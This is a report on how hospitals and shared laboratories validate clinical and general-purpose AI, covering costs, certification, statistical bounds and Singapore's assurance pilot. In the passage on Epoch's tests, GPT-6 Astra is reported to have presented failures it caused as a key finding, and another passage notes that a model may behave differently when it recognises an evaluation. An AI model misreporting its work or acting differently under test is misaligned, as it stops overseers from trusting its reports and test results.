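In the KLAS survey, evaluation could mean a limited pilot, a set of test cases run with the vendor, or a comparison with human work. Some leaders said validation was difficult when the AI was embedded in a vendor's platform or when they could not easily test it on their own data. Only 11 of 25 respondents said they had a data platform or other environment for testing third-party tools. So at least 12 of the 23 organisations (92%) that evaluated AI tools did so without such an environment, or without knowing whether they had one.

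The KLAS survey also covered only 27 health systems, and some questions evidently had only 25 answers (Pennic, 2026, *CCM and KLAS Research Report*). UPMC has an interest in the subject because its commercial arm runs a testing platform called Ahavi, and in 2025 gave an AI company, Penguin Ai, access to it as part of a partnership (Pennic, 2025, *Penguin Ai and UPMC Enterprises Partner to Accelerate AI Solutions*). This interest is a reason to treat the survey's emphasis on missing test environments with caution, although the finding fits the national data.

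Hospitals reported all these figures about themselves. The hospital association asked what share of models a hospital had evaluated, but not how many cases it used or what it did after a poor result. A hospital that reviewed 30 charts would therefore give the same answer as one that reviewed 12,000.

The amount of testing required has also grown. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of hospitals used AI in 2025. Hospitals that reported at least one use averaged about nine of the 16 uses listed, so one that took a year to test its sepsis model may have eight other uses still to test. The paper doesn't cover evaluation, so it is unclear whether testing kept up.

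### Whether the test is a formality

The people who run a local test may want the product to pass. Their department may already have spent months choosing it and persuading others to pay for it. The basic team that Awais and Rehman propose for a radiology department includes a "radiologist champion" and a contact at the vendor. Some organisations in the KLAS survey ran their test cases with the vendor and then asked the business side to sign off. The same team may choose the definition of a case, the threshold and the pass mark, and often nobody outside the hospital sees the results.

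Small samples make it easier for a weak product to pass. Suppose a hospital requires a sepsis model to have a sensitivity of at least 75%, and the model's true figure is 70%. The model will pass by luck about 20% of the time with 62 cases and about 4% of the time with 246. A team that fails the model and then retests it with a slightly different definition of sepsis gives it another chance to pass by luck.

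However, the result affects the hospital more directly than it affects a developer or laboratory. The hospital's nurses answer the false alarms, and they are rarely the people who chose the product. The Michigan researchers did publish their damaging result, but they worked at a university, which rewards publication. A community hospital is unlikely to have anyone in that position.

None of the surveys shows how often local tests are a formality. Even a count of rejected products would be hard to interpret, because a careful hospital may discard the worst ones before testing. The hospital association's 2024 survey gives some sign that responsibility is divided. About three-quarters of hospitals using predictive models said more than one group was accountable for evaluating them. But 60% named department leaders among those groups, and those leaders may have asked for the product.

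Some safeguards take few extra resources. The hospital can set the pass mark before anyone sees a result. Someone outside the purchasing department, such as the head of quality and safety, can decide which patients count as cases, and doctors can review the charts without seeing the model's scores. Publishing the result would also help other hospitals. These measures don't require more patients, but they do require a second person with the right skills, whom a small hospital may not have.

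### Tools that check the system and certificates that check the hospital

Radiology has more support for local testing than most specialties. AI is also easier to test there, because a radiologist normally reads each scan anyway and the AI's output can be compared with that reading. Awais and Rehman describe three programmes from the American College of Radiology, the main US professional body in the field.

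Two of them, AI-LAB and Assess-AI, concern the AI system itself. A hospital can use AI-LAB to develop a model or to evaluate one on its own images. Assess-AI is a registry for monitoring how algorithms perform in real use. A hospital using either still needs enough true cases and a sound reference standard. If a radiologist sees the AI's answer before writing a report, agreement between the report and the answer is weak evidence that either is right.

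The third programme, ARCH-AI, provides a framework for how a radiology practice acquires, deploys, maintains and monitors AI. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it does not show how well a particular product performs.

The Joint Commission's Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare certification, launched in June 2026, also covers procedures, but for whole hospitals and health systems. Its standards include governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, and monitoring and validating performance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the programme does not assess individual products or whether particular uses are appropriate.

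In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey became the first health system to earn the certification. According to Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the review covered how it manages AI safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training.

The certificate is also a weak guide to how thoroughly a hospital tests. The 2025 guidance behind it allows organisations to interpret local validation flexibly and fit it into their existing processes (HIT Consultant, 2025). *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Commission designed the certification to suit everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics. Some flexibility is unavoidable, because a fixed minimum of 246 cases would exclude most small clinics, but it means two certified hospitals may have tested the same model with very different rigour. The Commission could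 reduce this problem without excluding anyone by requiring each hospital to record how many true cases it used and the resulting margin of error.

Even if a system is certified, a small hospital may lack the staff to test it. Nong pointed to an earlier federal programme as a possible model for support. Its regional centres helped medical facilities adopt electronic records. Similar centres for AI could lend a statistician to several hospitals in turn and arrange for the hospitals to pool their cases.

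## What each arrangement costs and who pays

When a hundred hospitals each test the same system, they repeat much of one another's work. A shared laboratory could do part of that work once, but each hospital would still need to do some testing itself. Whether sharing saves money therefore depends largely on how much local testing the laboratory's report can replace.

### When a shared test saves money

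Suppose $n$ adopters each spend $c$ on validating the same system, so that together they spend $nc$. A shared test costs $F$ and replaces a share $s$ of each local test. The total is then

$$F + n(1-s)c$$

This is less than $nc$ only when $F < nsc$.

Suppose a local test costs $100,000, the shared test costs $500,000, and the shared test's report replaces 30% of each local test. Each adopter then saves $30,000, so the shared test saves money overall if there are at least 17 adopters. The table shows the results for 100 adopters under different assumptions. All the figures are made up.

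| Illustrative case with 100 adopters | Local tests only | With a shared test |
|---|---|---|
| The report replaces 30% of each local test | $10 million | $7.5 million |
| The report replaces 2% of each local test | $10 million | $10.3 million |
| Adopters use eight different versions, and each version needs its own shared test | $10 million | $11 million |
| Only 10 of the 100 would otherwise test | $1 million | $1.2 million |

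The share can be close to zero if every hospital fine-tunes its own copy, as the four health systems in the study of the Epic sepsis model did. If the share is 2%, sharing would need more than 250 adopters to pay for itself.

Frequent new versions cause problems when they split the adopters. With eight versions in use, each has only 12 or 13 adopters, fewer than the 17 needed. Frequent versions are also a problem if the laboratory retests every release but hospitals would have tested only once. If hospitals would have retested every release too, costs rise on both sides and the threshold stays at 17.

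In the last case, sharing costs $200,000 more, or about $2,200 for each of the 90 hospitals that get some evidence they would otherwise lack. If the report also led those 90 to do the remaining local work, the total would rise to $7.5 million and all 100 hospitals would have tested, so total spending is a poor measure of success here. The case is realistic because many US hospitals leave most of their predictive models unchecked.

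Shared testing looks even better when hospitals are choosing between products. KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reports that Yale Medicine compared six systems that warn when patients are getting worse and found huge differences, but the comparison took several days on a supercomputer. Suppose each hospital would otherwise test all six at $100,000 per system. If a laboratory tested them all for $3 million, and each hospital then checked only the best one for $70,000, sharing would save money once six hospitals took part. This assumes that the system that ranks best in the laboratory is also a good choice locally.

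### What local testing has cost

One of the few dollar figures for local work comes from Duke University's health system, which spent $217,138 to validate an application for chronic kidney disease and integrate it into clinical work (Sendak, Balu and Schulman, 2017, *Barriers to Achieving Economies of Scale in Analysis of EHR Data*). Sendak and colleagues estimated that repeating this across all US multihospital systems would cost $38.8 million, which implies about 179 systems at Duke's cost.

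That figure includes integration, which a hospital has to pay for even if it does no testing. Much of the work also has to happen on site. *Comment on "The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending"* (Sendak, Gulamali and Balu, 2024) explains that hospitals customise their record systems heavily, so each one needs significant effort to put its data into a common form. Hospitals would still have to do this work if they had a laboratory's report.

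*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) measures a Stanford audit in hours rather than dollars. The team audited two models that predict whether a patient will die within about a year, and averaged 115 person-hours in each of three settings, over 8 to 10 months. (KFF Health News gives 115 hours as the total for auditing two models, but the hours for the three settings add up to 344.) Analysis took 48 of the 115 hours. In the two settings where the team offered doctors chocolates for their help, organising the chocolates took about 24 hours, far longer than the doctors spent answering.

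The audit was cheap partly because the team used doctors' judgments as the reference standard instead of waiting to see which patients died. It asked the doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one or two years. It also helped that much of Stanford's data was already in a common format.

At an assumed $100 an hour, 115 hours would cost $11,500. If a $500,000 shared test replaced 30% of that work, it would need 145 adopters to break even. With Duke's figure, it would need only eight. The two projects covered different work, so the gap is weak evidence of which hospital was more efficient, but it shows how uncertain the savings from sharing are.

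The Stanford hours also give a rough idea of how much work could be shared. About 40 of the 115 hours went on rewriting code and presentations, and the team thought repeating the work would take 75 hours. If a laboratory supplied tested code, other hospitals might save about a third of the work, even where the laboratory's results didn't apply to their patients.

Brian Anderson said that one hospital was spending millions of dollars a year on a handful of models, which suggests that monitoring may cost more than the first test. But he declined to name the hospital to Fierce Healthcare. The figure is also second-hand and has no breakdown, so dividing it by the number of models would not give a reliable price for validation.

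Some hospitals may be spending little because their validation is incomplete. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, said he did not believe that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, KFF Health News reported. A participant at CHAI's October 2024 meeting guessed that health systems together spend "hundreds of millions of dollars" while the quality of each evaluation "is just what they can afford to do", according to Fierce Healthcare.

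### What shared tests and outside audits have cost

BeeKeeperAI gave no prices when it opened. Its chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the price would depend on what data a developer needed, how long they needed it, and how complex the model was. A simple test would be "not particularly expensive", while one that combined patient records, scans and genomic data would be a complex project. These prices might not reflect what the medical schools had already spent assembling the records.

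Building a test can cost far more than running it. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on work tasks from 44 occupations, cost $566,296 to create. The estimate multiplies the hours that experts probably spent reviewing tasks by average wages, and is probably too low. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites measured costs of several hundred dollars to run a frontier model once through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, and just over $2,200 for the most expensive run on a related test.

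So a laboratory may be able to retest new versions cheaply if a computer can grade the answers. But GDPval's expert reviewers took an average of 109 minutes per answer, so having experts grade a new model's answer to every task once would cost about $113,000 at the same wages.

A developer that restricts access to its model may also leave the tester with a larger bill. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits and found that more data or computing power could sometimes make up for less access. For some tasks, such as detecting whether a developer had reported a false response, access was decisive.

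Outside AI, the US government has run FedRAMP, a shared scheme for cloud security, since 2011. An independent assessor examines a cloud service, and federal agencies can reuse the result. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cloud Security* (2024) gives cost estimates from eight providers, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. Agencies that sponsored services mostly reported spending $69,000 to $400,000 on each. These estimates are hard to compare because respondents counted different things. One provider's $367,000 covered only the assessor's fee, while a small business's $3 million included staff and infrastructure.

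An older breakdown shows how little of the cost is the test itself. Federal Times (2016) reported averages for four vendors:

| Item | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Engineering | $1.1 million |
| Outside assessment | $500,000 |
| Documentation | $400,000 |
| Reviews and required updates | $250,000 |
| Continuous monitoring | $1 million a year |

FedRAMP also shows that reuse can be modest. By April 2023 there were 300 authorised services, and the 24 largest agencies had used authorisations 1,478 times, or about five times per service. With so few users, a shared test has to replace a large part of each user's own testing to save money overall. That is plausible for encryption, which works the same way in every agency, but less so for a sepsis model. GAO found that the government lacked the cost data to tell whether it was meeting its goal of making authorisation cheaper.

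Conformity assessments under the EU AI Act have no comparable record yet, because the duties for high-risk systems have not begun.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives rough estimates for audits of the most capable general-purpose models. An audit that takes a few weeks to a few months and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditors might cost $300,000 to $600,000. One that takes several months and relies mainly on direct evidence might cost $1 million or more, and continuous access with specialised checks could cost several million a year. Even the most expensive option is cheap per adopter when the cost is spread over thousands of them. But an audit of whether a model can help with cyberattacks replaces almost none of the work a hospital must do to check whether the model summarises patient records correctly.

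### Who should pay

Participants at CHAI's October 2024 meeting agreed that developers should pay for tests they seek before FDA review. They were divided over who should pay for tests that help a hospital decide whether to buy a system.

Some warned that if developers paid for testing, they would add the cost to their prices. They probably would, but this has the advantage that every customer contributes. A $500,000 test would add $5,000 to each of 100 contracts, and no hospital could leave the others to pay for it. The more serious objection was that a developer that pays may expect approval in return.

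A doctor from a large academic medical centre thought hospitals should pay, since they already pay to test products themselves. The doctor might be willing to pay a laboratory to take over some of this work. Another participant suggested that hospitals might pay more to avoid the conflict of interest. A laboratory that depends on hospitals for its income has good reason to look for the faults that matter to them, such as too many false alarms.

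Each hospital would rather another one paid first. FedRAMP has the same problem. Four of the providers GAO questioned had trouble finding an agency to sponsor their first authorisation, partly because agencies that wanted to use a service did not want to bear the cost of sponsoring it. A laboratory could charge hospitals to read its results, but then the small hospitals that most need the results might go without.

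One participant proposed that ten well-resourced health systems test products first and publish the results for everyone. Under the illustrative figures, the ten would together spend $500,000 on the shared test and save $300,000 on their own testing, leaving each $20,000 worse off. A wealthy health system could afford that, but it would need a reason to keep doing it.

The same doctor also suggested splitting the cost, with the developer's share growing over time. This would help a start-up that has few sales at first, and a hospital that contributes could ask for tests on patients like its own. Another participant thought that whoever profits from selling a product should pay part of the cost, and that hospitals should pay for their own governance. In a simple version, the developer would pay for the shared test and each hospital would pay for its remaining local work. Small hospitals would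 still have to find the money for their share.

Public money avoids the problem of who goes first. TEF-Health, a European network of testing facilities for health AI and robotics, has €60 million in funding for 2023 to 2027, according to EBRAINS, one of its 51 partners. The EU and participating countries provide the money. It also covers services such as consulting, so the total can't be converted into a price per test. TEF-Health offers small and medium-sized firms discounts or, in some calls, free services, while larger companies pay a set rate.

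When testing is subsidised, a developer that pays little may submit a product before it is ready, and a laboratory with a guaranteed budget has less reason to keep its costs down. The laboratory also depends on continued political support, which US health officials refused in 2025.

Governments could instead pay to reduce the cost of the local testing that no shared test can replace. Sendak and colleagues want national investment in health IT so that hospitals can adopt AI tools without each starting from scratch.

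Public money or a compulsory fee on developers seems the most workable way to fund a test that many hospitals would use but none would buy alone. Voluntary payment by developers is easier to set up, but BeeKeeperAI tried it and had no models to test when it opened.

### Whether testing costs favour large developers

Some people feared that CHAI's laboratories would favour large technology companies, partly because of who controlled the laboratories. The cost of testing could favour large companies on its own. A $500,000 test would cost 50% of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 million a year, but 0.1% for one that earns $500 million. Participants in FedRAMP's 2022 survey named cost as an obstacle to authorisation, including for small businesses.

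Small developers already pay for testing each time a hospital runs a pilot, because their engineers have to connect the software and answer questions. CHAI argued that an independent evaluation would get products to market faster, and a little-known start-up probably gains more from one than Microsoft does.

The formula for adopters also applies to developers. Suppose each customer's test costs the developer $50,000 in staff time, and a shared report cuts that by 30%, or $15,000. If the laboratory charges $500,000, the developer needs 34 customers before the report pays for itself. At $100,000, it needs seven. The reply is therefore right for a small company with a few dozen customers and an affordable laboratory, but not for a start-up with three customers. It is also wrong if hospitals accept the report but still run their full tests.

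Leaving all testing to hospitals can favour large companies too. Sendak and colleagues write that hospitals have an incentive to rely on AI from the vendor of their record system, even though that AI often performs poorly. They add that integration costs stop better products from spreading. The vendor's model is already connected to the hospital's data, while a start-up has to pay for that connection at every new site.

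Lower fees for small companies, as at TEF-Health, would answer part of the objection. But they would not reduce the cost of meeting the requirements, and in the FedRAMP breakdown, engineering cost more than twice as much as the outside assessment. A laboratory that only measured a sepsis model's performance would impose little of that cost, but one that also required particular security systems or documents could shut out small developers even if it tested their products for free.

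## Testing general-purpose models whose uses are unknown

The cost comparisons so far assumed that every adopter buys a system for the same job, which is true of a sepsis model. But a hospital that licenses an assistant built on a large language model may use it to draft referral letters, summarise records and translate leaflets, and its staff will find more uses later. Before testing such a model, a laboratory has to decide which uses to test it for.

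### The argument from intended use

A sceptic about central testing can argue as follows:

1. A test result is evidence that a system is fit only for a particular intended use.
2. A general-purpose model has no fixed intended use.
3. So no laboratory can certify a general-purpose model as fit.

Bielick and colleagues take a similar position. They reject the idea that "general-purpose models merit general-purpose evaluations", because clinical needs, data and ideas of what counts as a benefit differ from place to place.

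The first premise fits the ISO/IEC definition of validation, and evidence supports it. *Misaligned by design* (Stummer, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generative AI in primary care, describes a randomised study in which members of the public used language models to work out what condition a patient had and what to do about it. These participants did no better than people without the models, although the models scored close to the maximum when researchers tested them alone. So a good result in one use did not carry over even to a closely related one.

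A laboratory can usefully test a general-purpose model without knowing every use. Some properties matter whatever the use, such as whether the model will explain how to make a weapon. Tests can also show that a model is unfit for a particular use. For example, a model that invents facts in a third of its summaries is unsuitable for anyone who needs reliable summaries.

The second premise is true of the model the developer sells, but often false of the system an adopter deploys. A hospital that gives a model written instructions, connects it to patient records and restricts it to summarising one type of report has fixed an intended use. The laboratory that tested the underlying model may know nothing about that use.

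On this argument, testers cannot certify that a general-purpose model is fit for use in general. They could still certify something narrower, such as that a particular version summarises colonoscopy reports accurately. The usefulness of such a certificate depends on how much of the model's actual use it covers.

### How much a clean test result covers

Suppose a laboratory tests a model on $n$ cases drawn at random, and the model gets all of them right. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

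$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 cases without a failure, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. One failure among the $n$ cases would raise the bound to about $4.7/n$.

This bound applies to inputs like those in the test, and an adopter's inputs will be a different mix. Let $R$ be a number such that no kind of input is more than $R$ times as common in use as in the test. If questions about children make up 10% of a hospital's use and 2% of the test, $R$ is at least 5. No kind of failure can then be more than $R$ times as common in use as it was in the test, so the bound becomes

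$$\text{failure rate in use} \le \frac{3R}{n}$$

| Test cases, all correct | Same mix in test and use ($R = 1$) | $R = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

The calculation assumes that the model fails equally often on a given kind of input in the laboratory and in use. But a model may recognise that it is being evaluated and behave differently. If it does, laboratory results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in use, however well the laboratory chose its test cases.

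If some inputs in use had no chance of appearing in the test, $R$ is infinite and the test gives no bound. For example, Stummer and colleagues point out that good results in English on structured clinical text are not evidence about spoken consultations in Swedish or Finnish, some of them through an interpreter. A laboratory that tests only in English can't fix this by adding more English cases. If an adopter knew that untested inputs made up 2% of its use, it could add two percentage points to the bound for everything else. It still wouldn't know how the model handles that 2%, and with a general-purpose model nobody knows the share in advance.

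It is hard to estimate $R$ even for tests that imitate real jobs. In APEX-Agents, a benchmark of work done by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, professionals wrote the tasks and then revised them, partly with the help of language models, to make them harder. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* says it is unclear how unrepresentative of actual work the tasks became as a result.

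The number of possible uses also grows quickly. If 10 groups of staff use an assistant for 50 tasks in 4 settings, and it goes through 6 versions, there are 12,000 combinations. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% in each would take 300 correct answers per combination, or 3.6 million in all. At one minute per answer, an expert would need about 33 years of full-time work to check them.

Nobody would test that way, because results for similar combinations are related. An adopter could instead randomly sample 300 conversations from the assistant's actual use, check them in an afternoon at the same speed, and bound the average failure rate at 1%. But a combination that fails every time could still go unnoticed. Each version has 2,000 combinations, and a combination that accounts for 1 in 2,000 conversations has about a 14% chance of appearing in the sample.

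New versions also make old results obsolete. Stummer and colleagues describe a study that compared GPT-4's answers on Sweden's specialist examination in family medicine with those of randomly selected doctors. GPT-4 scored 1.6 points lower on a 10-point scale. When the researchers repeated the test after the release of GPT-4o, the gap was 0.7 points. Both models are now long out of date. The gap narrowed in this case, but adopters can't assume that every update will improve performance on their own tasks.

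### Testing for dangers that matter in any use

A laboratory can avoid the problem of unknown uses by testing for harms that do not depend on the adopter's purpose. For example, it can test whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and whether the model's safeguards stop people who try. Few organisations have the expertise for these tests, and the results are relevant to every customer, so it would make little sense for each hospital to repeat them.

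These tests also require different reasoning from the $3/n$ bound, because an attacker searches for an input that works rather than sending random ones. A laboratory therefore has to search too, since ten thousand harmless answers to ordinary questions would add very little evidence that an attack would fail. If the laboratory finds nothing, this shows that its own testers did not succeed with the time, skill and access they had.

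Safeguards depend more on a model's use than they seem to. Many adopters put their own filters, often called guardrails, around a model to block certain inputs and outputs. One lesson in AI Verify Foundation's *AI assurance reflections insights and readiness for 2026* is that organisations can't copy guardrails from one context to another. (The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, or IMDA.) A chatbot for public services in Malaysia, for example, has to avoid offending local religious, cultural and racial sensitivities, which a general safety test may not cover. A laboratory can test the safeguards built into the model, but somebody has to test the adopter's filters separately.

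Even a perfect result on all of these tests leaves open whether the model can do the adopter's job.

### Testing a defined class of uses

A laboratory can also choose a class of uses, such as conversations about health, and test many models on it. HealthBench does this with 5,000 conversations, scored against criteria written by 262 physicians. Stummer and colleagues call it an advance on multiple-choice tests, but note that each conversation stands alone, so HealthBench can't measure how a model performs over repeated visits by the same patient, which are much of a family doctor's work. In the terms used above, those visits are inputs that had no chance of appearing in the test.

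It is hard to decide how widely to draw the class of uses. "Clinical use" is too wide, because a model could get a high overall score by drafting good letters. Stummer and colleagues complain that people routinely confuse administrative work, such as drafting letters, with support for clinical decisions. They further divide decision support into bounded tasks, such as checking a prescription list for interactions, and open-ended ones, such as advising on a patient with several illnesses and problems at home.

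A class can also be too narrow to be useful. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. Narrow rules also give firms a reason to describe their use as slightly different from the one covered.

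Working through a list of classes may be slow. In August 2025, Google and three Singapore government agencies began testing AI agents that operate a computer as a person would. They chose three uses with different levels of risk, including automating quality-assurance tests in government, and worked on them for about four months, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents*. At that pace, a team would need more than five years to test agents on 50 tasks. This estimate is probably a little high, because the project also aimed to inform how organisations develop and govern agents, and later tests would probably go faster.

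A test of a class of uses is most useful for drawing up a shortlist. It does not cover uses outside the class and misses differences between uses within it. For example, two hospitals may both use a model to summarise medical reports, but give it different instructions and reports written in different styles.

### Testing the finished application in Singapore

Those differences matter less if the tester examines the finished application. Singapore tried this in its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025. It paired 17 organisations deploying generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other jurisdictions.

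AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) sets out the pilot's rules. Each application had to use at least one language model or similar model and be live or intended to go live. The tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed it. Testers had to examine the application, not only the underlying model, and run technical tests instead of checking whether the organisation followed a process. Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, seven of them only for a limited group of users. Twelve were for staff and five for outside users, and in 12 cases a person reviewed the output as part of the workflow.

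Each organisation first named the risks that mattered most to it. The most common was inaccurate or incomplete output, followed by breaches of regulations specific to the use and by unsafe content. The testers then chose measures for those risks, and the measures had little in common.

| Application | Risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Screening job candidates | Unfair bias | Impact ratios by sex and race |
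| Airport assistant | Refusing legitimate requests | Share of refused requests that it should have answered |
| Drafting emails to a bank's wealthy clients | Inaccurate statements | Rate of invented or contradictory statements |
| Public health chatbot | Unsafe content | Points for blocking requests outside its policy |

Testers used standard benchmarks mainly for general risks such as toxic content, because no public benchmark can contain the right answers to questions about a company's internal documents. Most of the organisations also had little historical data, so testers often created realistic or deliberately difficult test cases. The foundation advises others not to assume that suitable test data already exists.

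Grading was another bottleneck. Human reviewers and language models each graded outputs in 13 or 14 of the applications. AI Verify Foundation concludes that human review alone can't handle the volume, but that a model used as a judge needs careful design and calibration against human experts. If the judge can't recognise a kind of error, the $3/n$ bound doesn't cover it.

One of these tests covered an application at Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore. The application reads colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracts eight facts such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up according to US guidelines. The hospital hoped to use it on a large scale without a person checking each summary. Experts labelled about 100 past reports with the correct facts and recommendations. The testing firm, SoftServe, wrote the guidelines as computer rules and compared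 the application's output with the experts' answers, according to AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025). The two teams spent about 30 hours on the test, and the language model cost very little to run.

The team found that the application sometimes extracted a fact incorrectly but still made the right recommendation. A recommendation may rest on several criteria, so one error does not always change it, though the same error might change the recommendation for another patient. If the team had tested only the final recommendation, it would have counted these cases as successes. This is one reason the foundation advises testers to examine intermediate steps as well.

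The hospital and SoftServe kept the accuracy figures confidential. Even if every recommendation had been correct, 100 reports would only put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. That bound also requires a random sample, but the hospital had curated the set. At 2,000 reports a year, a 3% failure rate would mean 60 wrong recommendations. AI Verify Foundation notes that 100 documents can't capture the variety of real reports, and suggests that later work should calculate how many are needed, giving 1,000 as an example. With no failures, 1,000 random reports would lower the bound to 0.3%, but experts would have to label ten times as many reports.

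The pilot is good evidence that outside firms can test such applications, and it shows in detail how. It provides almost no evidence of how good the applications were or whether the test results predicted later performance, because the organisers did not ask to see the results. The participants had also agreed to outside testing, so they may have been more careful than most.

In practice this was mostly local validation by hired specialists. The testers could reuse their skills and software elsewhere, but the risks, data and correct answers came largely from each organisation. More can be shared when a vendor sells the same application to many customers, as was planned for five of the 17. But one of those five lets companies search their own documents, and a test on one company's documents may be a poor guide to the application's performance on another's.

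IMDA and the foundation have continued the work through a successor sandbox, which opened in July 2025 and was still matching organisations with testers in 2026, according to *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the sandbox's case studies now include education and legal services. According to the foundation, the sandbox does not give the applications regulatory approval, so taking part is not a form of certification. Participants in the original pilot did ask for a framework to accredit testing.

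Testing the finished application works best when the application has a narrow job. One of the 17 was a "productivity co-pilot" for staff at a government agency. Users can ask such a product for almost anything, even after it is finished, tested and live. The test also goes out of date when the developer replaces the underlying model, even if the adopter has changed nothing.

### Certifying the adopter's process

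If nobody can list the uses in advance, an assessor can check how the adopter handles new ones. This is the approach of the ISO/IEC 42001 and Joint Commission certificates described earlier. The assessor could ask whether the hospital keeps a register of approved uses, who may add to it, and whether anyone reviews a sample of the model's answers.

This is the only one of the four replies that can deal with a use nobody has thought of yet, but the resulting certificate would still not show how well the model performs.

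### When equal benchmark scores hide a 17-point gap

Adopters often choose between general-purpose models by comparing benchmark scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many of these scores in its Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the index. In November 2026, Epoch also gave six models, including these two, tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met that standard. Astra averaged 65% on the tasks, and Fable scored 17 points higher.

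An overall score can hide differences that matter to a particular buyer. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) compared two earlier models when their overall scores were close, at 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable scored 167 and Astra 164. A company that chose a model for programming by overall score alone would have picked the weaker one.

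Epoch's local test also showed what kind of mistakes the models made. In the previous round, held in October, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 65% still means a failed task, because a manager would reject or revise the work. They had dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A buyer can act on results like these more easily than on a difference of one or two points in an index.

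However, the sample was small. The October round had 11 tasks in five areas, and each model got one attempt at each task, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the November round was about the same size, the whole 17-point gap could come from two tasks that one model got almost entirely right and the other almost entirely wrong. If the difference between the models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error on the average difference would also be about 17 points. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had tied on Epoch's work at 65%.

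The newer models ranked differently on GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis with 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, law and finance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they considered it bad at software engineering. They chose domains where they expect the most advanced models to have the largest impact, and deliberately left out others such as government and real estate. A public agency therefore has little reason to prefer either their ranking or Epoch's over the other.

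These results support local tests, since the best model seems to depend on the work. But Epoch's tasks came from one organisation and were also more realistic than those in ordinary benchmarks. Their realism might explain the gap, and a shared laboratory can use realistic tasks too. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare AI agents' work on freelance projects with the work of paid professionals. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. So a central test can separate models clearly when its tasks resemble paid work. To find out how much local testing adds, several organisations would have to test the same models on their own work and compare the rankings.

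### Uses that nobody listed

Local validation can also miss new uses. A hospital may test an assistant on drafting referral letters and license it for all its doctors, one of whom then asks it whether two drugs interact. The contract, software and user are the same, but the assistant is now being used for clinical decisions rather than administration, which the hospital never tested. Staff may not see this as a new use they should report.

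Hospitals can lose track even of uses they have approved. Stummer and colleagues describe a Swedish evaluation of an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Users reported spending 4.7 minutes on each note, down from 6.7. The tool is lower-risk than decision support only if clinicians check what it writes, yet 138,196 of the 236,153 notes (59%) had no recorded editing time. Clinicians may have used those notes unchanged, edited them elsewhere or thrown them away. The evaluation had no comparison group, and the tool's vendor was partly responsible for reporting it.

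Published research gives hospitals little help in testing general-purpose models. According to Stummer and colleagues, a review of 519 studies of language models in health care found that only 5% used real patient data and barely 1% measured calibration or uncertainty. Hospitals and firms probably never publish most of their local tests. Singapore's case studies are unusual in describing the method, though the results remain confidential.

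An adopter can keep a record of its staff's conversations with the model, which no outside laboratory can do. A random sample of those conversations has the same mix of uses as recent practice, including uses nobody listed, so $R$ is close to 1 and the simple $3/n$ bound applies. The hospital could check 300 conversations each quarter, add any new use to its register, and test the risky uses separately with more cases. The reviewers would need permission to read conversations that may contain patients' details, and enough expertise to notice a wrong answer about a drug. The sample would miss anything staff type into an assistant on their own phones.

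## What outside testers and adopters are allowed to see

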